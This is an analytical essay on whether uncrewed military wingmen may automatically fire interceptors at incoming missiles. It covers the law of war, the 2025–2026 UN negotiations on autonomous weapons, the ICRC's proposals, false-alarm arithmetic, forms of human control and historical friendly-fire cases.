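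Whether interception counts as an attack makes less practical difference than it may seem. If it does, the full rules on proportionality and precautions apply. If it doesn't, the protocol still requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and falling debris is just as dangerous to the people below. Treating interception as an attack fits the protocol's wording better and also covers cases where the supposed missile turns out to be an aircraft.

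Flares and jamming fall outside the rules on attacks because misleading a missile's seeker is not normally an act of violence. Air forces have therefore been able to automate these defences without automating anything that those rules govern.

Debris is the main danger to civilians when everything works. A rough estimate of the number of people hit is

people hit = N × a × ρ

where N is the number of dangerous fragments, a is the area each one endangers, and ρ is the number of people outdoors per unit of area. Suppose an interception produces 40 such fragments that each endanger half a square meter. Together they endanger 20 square meters. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometer outdoors, the expected number hit is 0.001, or one person in a thousand interceptions. Over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometer outdoors, it is 0.2, or one in five.

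Letting the missile through can be worse, because the wingman then falls too. If the wreck and its fuel endanger 1,000 square meters, the expected number of people hit in the same city is ten. It seems sensible to count the lives saved by preventing this, but it is unclear how the law does so, since the protocol weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A planner also has a duty to look for a safer route, and a wingman routed around the city is easier to justify than one that flies over it and relies on this calculation.

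An interceptor that misses its target also falls to the ground and can kill people there. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and Polish investigators concluded that it was a Ukrainian air-defense missile fired during a Russian attack. A self-destruct device reduces this risk but creates more debris.

### The Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Since 2024, a group of government experts has been drafting elements for a possible agreement. Neither the draft of December 2025 nor the definition in the final report exempts defensive weapons.

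The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator carrying out those tasks. It did not exclude a weapon just because a human had set the target's parameters, or because it could be used only to destroy objects. GGE on LAWS left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which a state could later use to try to exempt missile defense. Under the draft, states would also limit targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, ensure they could deactivate the weapon in time, and use it only against military objects. A wingman that may fire four interceptors at missiles, inside a marked area and for one hour, would fit within these limits fairly easily.

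The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Its definition is narrower in one respect, because the weapon must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That could exclude a small interceptor that can hit only missiles, but probably not a wingman that carries AMRAAMs, even if its automatic mode is meant only for missiles. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

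The chair's explanation does not settle whether software that blocks a drone from firing at aircraft removes its capability to do so. If a technician can remove the block in an afternoon, it is weak evidence that the drone cannot attack aircraft. Arming the drone with an interceptor too slow and short-ranged to catch a fighter is better evidence, though even that interceptor could hit a friendly aircraft flying alongside.

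Listing "incoming missiles" as the permitted target would not take a weapon outside the definition either, because the chair said that a weapon still meets it if it chooses its own targets within a class. The only exception is a group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation. The United States draws a similar distinction between a specific target group and a general class.

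The definition may also cover equipment not usually considered a weapon. It includes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", which EJIL: Talk! points out is looser than the earlier wording, which required functional integration. In a network, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because its data can feed one. A self-protection suite that only releases flares would fall outside the definition. If the suite's missile detector also passed tracks to an interceptor, the detector could become part of a lethal autonomous weapon system, and states might have to include it in a legal review.

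Turkey made the only direct reference to self-protection in the session before the adoption. Its delegate said that Turkey understands one paragraph on human control not to rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". The chair agreed to record the statement, and no other delegation spoke. The statement shows what Turkey, which is developing the Kızılelma, wants to keep doing. It does not make Turkey's reading the group's, though other states may now find it harder to say they were unaware of it.

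*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) relays a Washington Post account that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the final report on its last day. These included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. Read strictly, the review requirement would have ruled out firing an interceptor automatically, so its removal helps anyone who wants a wingman to do that. Predictability and reliability would have been easier to accept for a missile defense than for most weapons, because a defense that fires unpredictably endangers its own side.

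### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that treats autonomous weapons differently depending on what they strike. ICRC (2026) defines these weapons much as the Pentagon does, and objects that the user cannot know exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC reasons that these objects are very unlikely to be civilian when the weapon strikes, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon. Earlier drafts contained a similar limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

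A wingman that shoots only at missiles is therefore among the least objectionable autonomous weapons by the ICRC's criteria. It would still have to meet the other requirements the ICRC supports, including human control and testing in realistic conditions.

But the ICRC's distinction depends on the target, not on whether the weapon fires in self-defense. A radar is a military objective by nature, even if the wingman goes looking for it. A crewed fighter is presumably one too, since the ICRC's list includes tanks and warships, which also have people inside. The proposed ban applies when people trigger the weapon or when its target profile represents them, and a weapon whose target profile is a fighter's radar echo arguably meets neither condition. The ICRC's limit thus has the same gap as the Pentagon's "materiel targets". It would permit the automatic interceptor, but also a wingman that goes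 looking for radars and, arguably, crewed fighters.

### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' report went to a review conference of the convention's members in Geneva, which had the power to start treaty negotiations. Russia had already stated its position at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate wanted a mandate to negotiate and complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs from the report at the last minute.

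The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. At around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. The experts are to report back in 2028, and the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

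The instrument could still be binding, but any single member can prevent that because the convention works by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, Stanciuc reports, and diplomats named Britain, Turkey and Israel among the other countries that resisted binding rules. Several of these governments are buying or building uncrewed wingmen.

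Until at least 2028, then, an automatic interceptor on a wingman is subject to the UN Charter and the existing law of war, but not to any treaty written for such weapons. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

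## Do the reasons for trusting automatic decoys apply to automatic missiles?

Only some of the reasons for trusting automatic decoys apply to automatic missiles, even in the narrowest case, where a wingman fires an interceptor at a missile already in flight. Replacing the flare with an interceptor weakens some of the five features that made automatic flares acceptable, and removing the crew weakens others.

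| Why air forces accept automatic flares | With an interceptor instead | With nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| A person has too little time | Still true if detection is late | Still true, but waiting puts no crew at risk |
| A sensor can recognize the threat | Partly true | No change |
| The effects stay close to the aircraft | No longer true | No change |
| Mistakes are cheap | No longer true | No change |
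| The crew chooses the mode and its own lives are at stake | Still true on a crewed aircraft | No longer true |

### Time and recognition

Of the reasons for trusting automatic decoys, the shortage of time applies best to automatic missiles. If a wingman detects an incoming missile late, no operator can approve an interceptor before impact, just as a distracted pilot may be too slow to release flares. But even when there is no time for a person to decide, firing without approval may not be justified. On a crewed aircraft, doing nothing may kill the crew, so almost any response is better than none. An uncrewed wingman that holds fire can still release flares and turn away. If both fail, the air force loses an aircraft that it bought partly because its loss would be acceptable.

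Recognition is a weaker reason to trust automatic missiles, because releasing flares requires very little information. If a missile is probably nearby, releasing flares makes sense whoever fired it and whatever it is aimed at. Launching an interceptor requires knowing both, since friendly aircraft fire missiles too. Suppose the crewed leader, flying 3 kilometers behind the wingman, fires at an enemy ahead. The wingman's detector registers a hot rocket motor approaching fast from behind. An automatic dispenser would waste a few flares, but an automatic interceptor could destroy the leader's missile. The leader could announce each launch over the data link, as long as the enemy isn't jamming it.

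A missile is easier to recognize than most targets. It is small, usually flies faster than any aircraft nearby, and stays on a nearly constant bearing from its target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" their surroundings are, and finds it easier to imagine them reliably targeting ships and planes than individual people. A missile in open sky is close to the cleanest case, but Patriot's software classified two friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003.

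### How far the effects reach

Flares burn out within seconds, a short distance from the aircraft. But an interceptor flying at 700 meters per second would reach a leader 2 kilometers away in just under three seconds. Because the wingman's job is to fly with friendly aircraft, its mistakes endanger any of them within the interceptor's range.

Wingmen with automatic interceptors could also trigger each other's fire. If one fires at a real missile and its interceptor passes close to a second wingman, the second may detect a fast, hot object and fire at it. The first could then treat that shot as another attack. A slower version of this problem occurred off Kuwait in 1991, when one ship's chaff triggered another ship's gun. The simplest precaution is to let only one wingman in a formation fire automatically, although the others then depend on it for protection.

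### The false-alarm problem

Suppose wingmen fly 1,000 sorties and come under missile attack on 10 of them. Their detector catches 95 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other sorties. That makes 9.5 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so 84 percent of all alarms are false.

As with flare dispensers, false alarms dominate because real attacks are rare. The general formula is

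false share = f × (1 − a) / (f × (1 − a) + d × a)

where a is the share of sorties with an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the enemy attacked on 100 of the 1,000 sorties, the false share would fall to 32 percent. Automatic fire is thus easier to defend during a mass attack than on a routine patrol.

With flares, 49.5 false alarms waste about 200 cartridges, at four per release, which armies can accept. In 2005 the US Army sent helicopters and small transport planes to the Middle East with a new missile detector that released flares automatically. It stopped using the detector because of false alarms, then allowed it again after extra training. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judged the detector effective and suitable for combat in Iraq and Afghanistan in its report *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures / Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*,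 and the Army approved full-rate production in May 2006. An army would probably not bring back an automatic missile so quickly after the same complaint.

With interceptors, the same detector launches 49.5 live missiles by mistake per 1,000 sorties. Many would have nothing to hit, but some might home in on a friendly aircraft. If one mistaken shot in 50 destroys a friendly fighter, the air force loses about one fighter per 1,000 sorties.

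The benefit may be no larger. Suppose flares alone would defeat half of the 9.5 missiles the detector catches, and interceptors stop 60 percent of the rest. The interceptors then save just under three wingmen. At roughly $28 million each, three wingmen cost about as much as one F-35A, so the air force roughly breaks even financially and may also lose a pilot. These rates are invented, but they show how an error rate that is only a nuisance with flares can cancel the benefit of an interceptor.

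### Adding a second sensor

The wingman could fire only when two sensors agree, for example an infrared detector and a radar. Suppose the second sensor has the same error rates as the first.

| Condition for firing | Real attacks answered | False alarms answered | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Two sensors whose errors are independent | 9.0 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Two sensors, with half of the first one's false alarms also fooling the second | 9.0 | 24.8 | 73% |

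If the errors are independent, the second sensor prevents 95 percent of the mistaken shots and loses only about one real interception per 2,000 sorties. Confirming the target may also take a second or so, which brings the interception closer to the wingman.

But the errors that matter most are probably not independent. Sunlight on water may trigger an infrared detector but would not trigger a radar, whereas both sensors would detect a friendly jet because it is solid, hot and fast-moving. The second sensor would therefore remove mostly harmless false alarms and leave many of the dangerous ones. To catch those, the software needs a different kind of information, such as the reported positions of friendly aircraft or a strict minimum speed.

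Militaries already set different error limits for different responses. Haystead, writing in the journal JED, quotes requirements for a US Army missile warning system that set one limit for false alarms that release flares and another for false cues that trigger a laser jammer. A wingman could likewise release flares on one sensor's alarm but require much stronger evidence before launching an interceptor. The flares would be a cheap, immediate response to a doubtful threat, and would give the wingman a second or two to check whether the threat is real.

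### Who chooses the mode and who bears the risk

A helicopter crew that switches its decoy dispenser to automatic is deciding mainly about its own survival. If the dispenser malfunctions, the crew notices and can switch it back. The person who switches on a wingman's interceptor may be on the ground hundreds of kilometers away. That person is more likely to keep an uncrewed aircraft, but the pilots flying near it bear most of the risk.

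Giving the switch to the lead aircraft's pilot would restore part of the original arrangement. That pilot is probably within the interceptor's range and so has a personal reason to turn off a defense that seems unreliable.

The comparison with flares is even closer when the wingman protects the leader, because the pilot chooses the mode and his or her own life depends on it. By this reasoning, a military should be more willing to accept automatic fire to defend the pilot than to defend the wingman. However, the Pentagon's 2023 exemptions attach more conditions to protecting a crewed aircraft than to protecting an uncrewed one.

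### Approval, veto and authority in advance

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, adapt a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects a target but waits for a person's approval. At the fourth, software selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it. At the lowest, software attacks within limits people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

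Only approval, veto and advance limits are realistic for a wingman with ten seconds' warning. Approval and veto have opposite results when the operator is too slow, though they may look similar on a screen. If the operator never answers in time during the 59 alarms in the single-sensor example, a wingman that needs approval never fires and relies on flares against the 9.5 real missiles. Under a veto, it fires all 59 times, 49.5 of them by mistake.

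How useful a veto is depends on how long the operator has to use it. If the wingman launches two seconds after detection and signals take half a second to travel to the operator and back by satellite, the operator has 1.5 seconds. In laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after an expected light comes on, and take longer when they have to choose between responses. So 1.5 seconds is long enough to press a button but hardly long enough to find out whether the alarm is false. Waiting five seconds before launch would give the operator 4.5 seconds, but with detection at 10 kilometers, the interception would happen about 2.1 kilometers from the wingman instead of 3.3.

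An interceptor that accepts an abort command gives the operator more time to intervene without delaying the launch. In the same example, the interceptor flies for 4.7 seconds before it meets the missile, so the operator has about six seconds in all. The operator would have less time if a friendly fighter were close to the wingman.

More time helps only if the operator uses it well. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions a machine has already made. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes the French Crotale air-defense system, whose operator has a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor, a much smaller power than stopping a shot.

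A wingman's operator would also get little practice. In the example above, an alarm comes about once in 17 sorties and a real attack once in 100. An operator who has seen five false alarms in a row may well cancel the first real alarm.

People can be very good at doubting a machine when they have more time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a warning of incoming American nuclear missiles was false. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, use the case to argue that software following set parameters could not have felt that something was wrong. But Petrov had minutes to think, so his case is weak evidence of how well people would judge with only two seconds to veto.

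### Limits set before takeoff

When nobody can judge each shot, the alternative is to set limits in advance. Wood (2026) argues that such limits can amount to meaningful control even when nobody is watching the weapon. Similarly, a thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose, and the owner remains responsible for the result. Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control over the rules is what matters.

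For a wingman, the rules might permit fire only at objects faster than 900 meters per second, on a nearly constant bearing, inside a marked zone and during the next 20 minutes, with no more than two launches. The minimum speed would exclude almost every friendly aircraft. It would also exclude a heat-seeking missile that averages 600 meters per second, so the wingman would have to rely on flares against it. The cap on launches would limit the damage if the other rules were wrong.

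Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home. This works because an attacker picks the time and place. A defender has to respond when the enemy fires, which may well be when friendly aircraft are close to the wingman. Limits on place and time therefore prevent fewer mistakes for a defensive weapon than Wood's example suggests, so the limits on speed and bearing have to prevent more.

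Commanders also need to know how the weapon behaves before setting sensible limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, relies on exercises and trials to provide that knowledge. Exercises for a wingman would have to include friendly missiles and jammed links, because a test against a single missile in an otherwise empty sky would reveal none of the errors described above.

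Amoroso and Tamburrini accept advance limits alone only if time and space are so restricted that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. Their position is safer in principle, but a 1.5-second veto does little to prevent a mistaken first shot. A wingman's advance limits therefore have to prevent that mistake, since the veto is useful mainly for preventing a second one.

### The easiest case to justify

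Even some firm supporters of human control accept automatic defense against missiles. By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to select the target or choose among targets that software suggests. States would have to agree on an exception for anything less, including a person approving a target that software has selected. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept giving a person only a veto if the weapon's sole function is to defend against objects, as with the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. They point out that states have not challenged the autonomy of these systems in international talks. Wood similarly calls anti-missile and active protection systems unobjectionable, and warns that requiring direct human control over every attack would prohibit them.

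There are good reasons for this view. The target is an approaching weapon with nobody inside, and destroying it does not harm the people who fired it. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, keep somebody accountable, and prevent machines from deciding about people's lives. An interceptor aimed at a missile raises little concern about machines making such decisions, and a named commander who switches it on can be held accountable. Stopping a malfunction is the hard part because there are only a few seconds to act.

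A wingman may still fail their test. They require "sufficiently structured" surroundings, but a wingman flies among friendly aircraft and missiles. They also want more human control over weapons that use learned decision-making or operate in swarms, and future wingmen may do both. A wingman that carries AMRAAMs to attack aircraft is not a purely defensive weapon, even if its interceptors are. The exception fits a separate interceptor system with its own sensors and simple rules much better than it fits a defensive mode in the software that also runs the wingman's attacks.

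Horowitz argues more generally that when a sailor switches a Phalanx to automatic because there are too many threats to handle by hand, the sailor and the commander have both exercised judgment, although nobody approves each burst. That is a fair description of how people control such a gun. But his statement that navies have used it "safely for decades" is too generous, because Phalanxes hit an American battleship in 1991 and shot down an American aircraft in 1996.

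### How practice sets the standard

Bode and Huelss object to this reasoning from what militaries already do. They distinguish fundamental norms, such as human rights, from procedural norms, which are an organization's sense of the efficient or proper way to do a job. States debate fundamental norms in public, while procedural norms come from developing, testing and using weapons, mostly out of public view. A method that works can come to seem legitimate as well as useful, and rivals feel pressure to adopt it. Their main example is the American drone campaign, which in their view set precedents for killing that other states can now use.

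Bode concludes that decades of using automated air defenses have made reduced human control seem appropriate, although nobody set out to lower the standard. Engineers began automating these weapons in the 1960s because crews were too slow against low-flying anti-ship missiles, and 89 states now operate air-defense systems.

Bode also warns that militaries may eventually use any capability that a weapon already has. Many attack drones that circle while searching for a target appear able to strike without human approval, although their makers say a person is in control. The Turkish company STM, for instance, advertised an autonomous mode for its Kargu-2. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that the drone had attacked militias in Libya without human supervision, STM said that operators fully perform its missions. A wingman with an automatic defensive mode would already have most of the software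 for an automatic attack.

Horowitz's article is a good example of what worries Bode and Huelss. It moves from the Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship, to a missile that finds its own target after launch, and then to an imagined future wingman that a commander has authorized to hunt crewed enemy bombers. Horowitz calls the wingman a harder case and expects rigorous testing first, but the article justifies all three on the same ground, that a responsible person authorized the use of force.

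The Pentagon's exemptions also fit the theory, since they spread from crewed platforms to uncrewed vehicles between 2012 and 2023. This doesn't prove that the earlier practice caused the later rule. Missiles have become faster and drones more common, and either change could have led officials to the same exemption even without Phalanx.

Militaries have sometimes moved toward less automation. Bode and Huelss mention cancelled American programs and a reluctance in the US military to leave attack decisions to software. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a clearer case, the original British Brimstone missile, which searched for targets by itself. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently had its missiles modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. After decades of automatic flares, no fighter in service is publicly known to carry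 an automatic interceptor. Accepting automatic decoys seems to make automatic missiles easier to justify, but not inevitable.

Bode proposes that governments make these choices openly instead of letting them accumulate. For a wingman, that would mean stating exactly why automatic fire is acceptable, for example because the target is a missile, two different sensors have confirmed it, and a pilot within range controls the switch. The same approval would then not cover a later weapon without those features. If a government's only stated reason is that aircraft have always defended themselves automatically, somebody could use it to justify almost any weapon they call defensive.

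## Where does defense become attack?

Few people would call it an attack when a wingman shoots down an incoming missile. Firing at the aircraft that launched the missile or the radar guiding it is different, because people may die, the software's identification of the target is less certain, and an operator usually has more time to decide. Moving from the first kind of shot to the second would take little change, because the sensors that trigger jamming in equipment already in service can also supply targets for missiles.

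### From jamming to shooting first

A crewed fighter is flying with two wingmen during a crisis, before war has begun. The leading wingman is 35 kilometers from a ground radar that guides a missile battery, and 60 kilometers from an enemy fighter. The enemy fighter and the wingman are closing at 500 meters per second, and missiles approach at 1,000 meters per second. The table lists what the wingman could do, from mildest to most aggressive. The entries in the last column are judgments.

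| Act | Trigger | Target | People aboard? | Time available | How certain the machine can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam the radar | Signal matches the threat library | Radar's receiver | Operators, but jamming does not injure them | Seconds to minutes | Fairly certain of the type of radar |
| Release decoys | Missile warning | Missile's seeker | No | About 10 seconds | Often wrong, but mistakes are cheap |
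| Destroy the missile | Object on a collision course | Missile | No | About 10 seconds | Fairly certain of the course, less so of who fired it |
| Fire at the aircraft that launched it | Detected launch | Enemy fighter | Probably a pilot | Up to 60 seconds | Less certain, because it has to link the missile to one aircraft |
| Fire at a radar that is tracking but has not fired | Radar lock | Radar | Operators inside or nearby | Unknown, since the battery may never fire | Fairly certain of the signal, not of an attack |
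| Fire at an approaching aircraft that has neither fired nor tracked | Course and speed | Aircraft | Perhaps | About 2 minutes | Very uncertain |

Shooting back at the enemy fighter may not save the wingman. If the fighter launches from 60 kilometers, its missile arrives in 60 seconds. If the wingman fires back five seconds after that launch, when the fighter is 57.5 kilometers away, and its missile closes at the same speed, it hits the fighter 2.5 seconds after the enemy's missile arrives. The shot could still help by making the enemy pilot turn away and stop guiding the first missile, or by preventing a second launch. But the best argument for an automatic interceptor, the shortage of time, hardly applies here, because an operator with a minute to decide has time for a five-second approval.

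The wingman also has to identify which aircraft fired the missile. At 60 kilometers, a bearing error of one degree shifts the apparent launch position by about a kilometer, so a sensor with that error cannot distinguish between two fighters flying a kilometer apart.

American pilots have often fired at radars that were only tracking them. After the 1991 Gulf War, US and allied aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. In November 1996, US Secretary of Defense William Perry explained that if an aircraft's warning equipment indicated that a radar was tracking it, the pilot was free to launch an anti-radiation missile at the radar (Kozaryn, 1996, *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*).

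The two launches that prompted Perry's remarks show how uncertain that trigger can be. An F-16 pilot fired on Saturday, 2 November. The next day the Pentagon said that the aircraft's instruments had misled the pilot and that no Iraqi radar activity had been confirmed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Didn’t Target Pilot Who Fired Missile in Iraq*. By Friday, after debriefing the pilots and checking flight data and other intelligence, the Pentagon had concluded that Iraqi radars had locked on both times, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says Pilots Were Right to Fire* reports. A wingman's software would have to make that judgment in seconds rather than six days.

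A warning can also come from a real but harmless radar. After another pair of launches over southern Iraq, a senior Pentagon official suggested the pilots may have mistaken an ordinary ground radar for one that guides missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Jets Again Fire on Iraqi Targets*.

There may also be a precedent for the most aggressive act, firing at an aircraft that has neither fired nor tracked. On 5 January 1999, Iraqi MiG-25 fighters illuminated two American F-15s with their radars, and the F-15s fired four missiles. About 15 minutes later and 130 kilometers away, two F-14s saw another pair of MiG-25s in the no-fly zone and fired two more, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. Its account of the F-14s does not mention a radar lock. Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that all six missiles missed.

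A Pentagon spokesman, Ken Bacon, said that American aircraft could do what was necessary to protect themselves "and to enforce the no-fly zone". Enforcing the zone gave the F-14s a reason to fire even if the MiGs were no danger to them. An uncrewed wingman with no such mission would have to justify firing by the other aircraft's hostile intent, which software can hardly judge from course and speed.

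### One set of sensors for jamming and targeting

The Rafale's SPECTRA suite already connects defense with attack. Thales advertises an "offensive capability" that displays the suite's combined sensor data in the cockpit as tracks. The crew can use these tracks to target threats "when the defensive mission requires their neutralization".

Jamming needs less accurate data than most attacks, mainly a radar's type and direction. A crew bombing the radar by coordinates also needs its distance, which passive ranging can get wrong by a kilometer or more. A missile that homes in on the radar's own signal can tolerate an error that large, so combining one with a self-protection suite requires little new sensing.

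The Rafale shows its tracks in the cockpit, so the crew presumably decides whether to attack. A wingman has no cockpit, so its tracks would have to go either to an operator over the data link or straight to the software that controls its weapons. Either arrangement could use the same sensors and the same missile.

### How HARM protects the aircraft that carries it

The American HARM, an anti-radiation missile in service since the 1980s, has a self-protect mode. The Navy manual text *HARM Missile* describes the mode's targets as immediate threats to the aircraft.

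*Texas Instruments (Raytheon) AGM-88 HARM* (Kopp, 1998) describes the missile's self-protection mode. The aircraft's radar warning receiver identifies radars in every direction, and a launch computer gives the missile a list of them in order of priority. After launch, the missile turns toward the first radar on the list, even if that radar is behind the aircraft, and homes in on its signal. If the radar switches off, the missile automatically looks for the next one.

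As with flares and jamming, people decide beforehand much of what a HARM anti-radar missile will attack. Kopp writes that users can program newer HARMs to attack almost any transmitter, including air traffic control and weather radars, so a mistake in the target list could send the missile toward an airport.

Sources disagree about whether the computer or the aircrew launches the AGM-88 HARM in self-protect mode. Parsch's *Raytheon (Texas Instruments) AGM-88 HARM* (2002) says that the computer picks the target, passes the data to the missile and launches it, and mentions manual firing only for a different mode. But the U.S. Navy's *Navy Training System Plan for the AGM-88 High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missle System* (1999) says that the aircrew employs the missile. The US military's *Multiservice Procedures for Antiradiation Missile Employment in a Joint Environment* (2002) calls the "human operator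 in the loop" a key element in preventing friendly fire. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* says the missile needs "minimum aircrew input", which fits either account.

Most likely, the computer prepares the HARM shot and a crew member releases the missile. Some official accounts of launches over Iraq say that the pilot fired and others say only that the aircraft did, but none mentions a missile launching by itself. If a crew member does release the missile, HARM is a precedent for letting a computer choose a target in self-defense, but not for letting it fire.

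The risk of hitting the wrong radar is a good reason to keep a person involved. According to the 2002 procedures, anti-radiation missiles cannot distinguish friend from foe and may not home in on the radar the crew fired at. In 1991, Iraq and the coalition against it both used the Hawk and SA-6 missile systems, so the same radar signal could come from either side.

HARM also creates pressure to shoot early. Parsch gives its speed as above Mach 2, or very roughly 700 meters per second, and some of the missiles it protects against are faster. To hit the radar before the enemy's missile reaches the aircraft, HARM needs a head start of

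head start = D × (1/h − 1/m)

where D is the distance between aircraft and battery, h is HARM's speed and m is the enemy missile's speed. At 35 kilometers, with an enemy missile flying at 1,000 meters per second, the head start is 15 seconds. A commander who wants HARM to destroy the radar in time therefore has to let crews fire while the radar is only tracking. That is a serious military argument for the rule Perry described.

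But frightening the operators may be enough to silence a radar. A pilot who flew over northern Iraq recalls in Air & Space Magazine's *Above & Beyond* that, according to intelligence debriefings, a HARM launch often made an Iraqi site shut down its radar. The Iraqis also listened to American radio and knew the code word for a launch.

Kopp calls the self-protect mode defensive and the long-range mode, used against radars already known to the crew, essentially offensive. But once the missile starts homing, it behaves the same way in both modes. Its successor, the AARGM, is equally suited to defense and attack. *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM)*, a manufacturer's briefing (Larratt, 2009), says the missile detects, identifies and locates radars autonomously. The War Zone's *EA-18G Bristles With Rare Four Anti-Radiation Missile Loadout On Yemen Mission* explains that crews can use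 such missiles to protect other aircraft or to hunt for air defenses.

### Possible dividing lines

The clearest rule would let a wingman destroy munitions but not aircraft, vehicles or ships. But the rule only works if the software can tell a munition from an aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had fired in "perceived self-defense". The crew believed it was firing at a missile, so a munitions-only rule would not have saved the two men on board. Attack drones such as the Shahed are also hard to classify because they are both aircraft and munitions.

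Another rule would forbid automatic fire at anything with people inside, but sensors often cannot detect whether anyone is there. An uncrewed enemy fighter can produce much the same radar echo as a crewed one. At a missile battery, the operators may sit in a separate vehicle from the radar, and Parsch notes that the AARGM can also strike a site's control vehicle. The Pentagon's limit to "materiel targets" does not help much, because that term probably covers radars and fighters whether or not they have crews. The rule is also too loose, since it would have let Iran's air defenses automatically shoot down the unarmed American RQ-4 in 2019, although the drone was not attacking anything.

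A rule of waiting for the enemy to launch relies on a definite event, but a launch doesn't establish who the target is or who should be shot in return. In the Air & Space Magazine account, a missile was in the air near Mosul, but the warning receivers on the pilot's aircraft and its wingman showed no radar tracking either of them. Escorting aircraft fired HARMs at a battery anyway. That may well have been sensible for the patrol, but neither aircraft could have shown that it was defending itself. The rule also permits a shot after the enemy has missed and stopped firing, when shooting back is closer to retaliation than to defense.

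A distance limit would be easy to program, but it could rule out justified shots and allow unjustified ones. A wingman limited to firing at threats within 50 kilometers could not have fired back at the Pakistani fighters that reportedly hit an Indian Rafale from about 200 kilometers away in May 2025. The same limit would have allowed it to fire at the Russian fighters that came within meters of an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023, although they fired no weapons and shooting them down would have been very hard to justify.

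The last candidate is whether the threat is still active. This works fairly well for a missile, which remains dangerous until it hits, misses or falls, but less well for a radar, which can switch off and on. On 7 January 1999, an F-16 fired a HARM at an Iraqi Roland, a mobile missile system. The Roland's radar stopped transmitting exactly when the HARM was due to arrive, so the Pentagon assumed a hit, although it had no picture, according to *Strike Four* (Kozaryn, 1999). The operators could also have switched the radar off. A HARM that has already locked on continues toward the radar's last position after the signal stops, so it can hit a radar that has switched off since the launch. Holding fire because a radar has gone quiet can also be a mistake. In 1986, a Libyan missile radar fell silent after an American attack and was working again within hours, according to the US military manual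 *Joint Pub 3-01.4* (1995).

The rules work better in combination. Together, they would let a wingman fire automatically only at an uncrewed munition that is already in flight, on a collision course and a few seconds away. Destroying the incoming missile is the only use of a weapon that meets all these conditions. The rules would not have prevented the misidentification of the Tornado, but they would stop software from deliberately targeting a fighter or a radar. The drawback is that the enemy can keep firing until the wingman runs out of interceptors. The operator could still order a shot at the launcher, and in the example has up to a minute to do so before the first missile arrives.

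### When the mission provokes the attack

A wingman that fires only in self-defense can still start a battle, because its commander decides where it flies. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Suppression of Enemy Air Defense (SEAD)* (2001) describes how this works in crewed operations. An enemy that fires at aircraft entering its airspace exposes its weapons to attack, but if it holds fire, the aircraft will probably destroy the target they protect.

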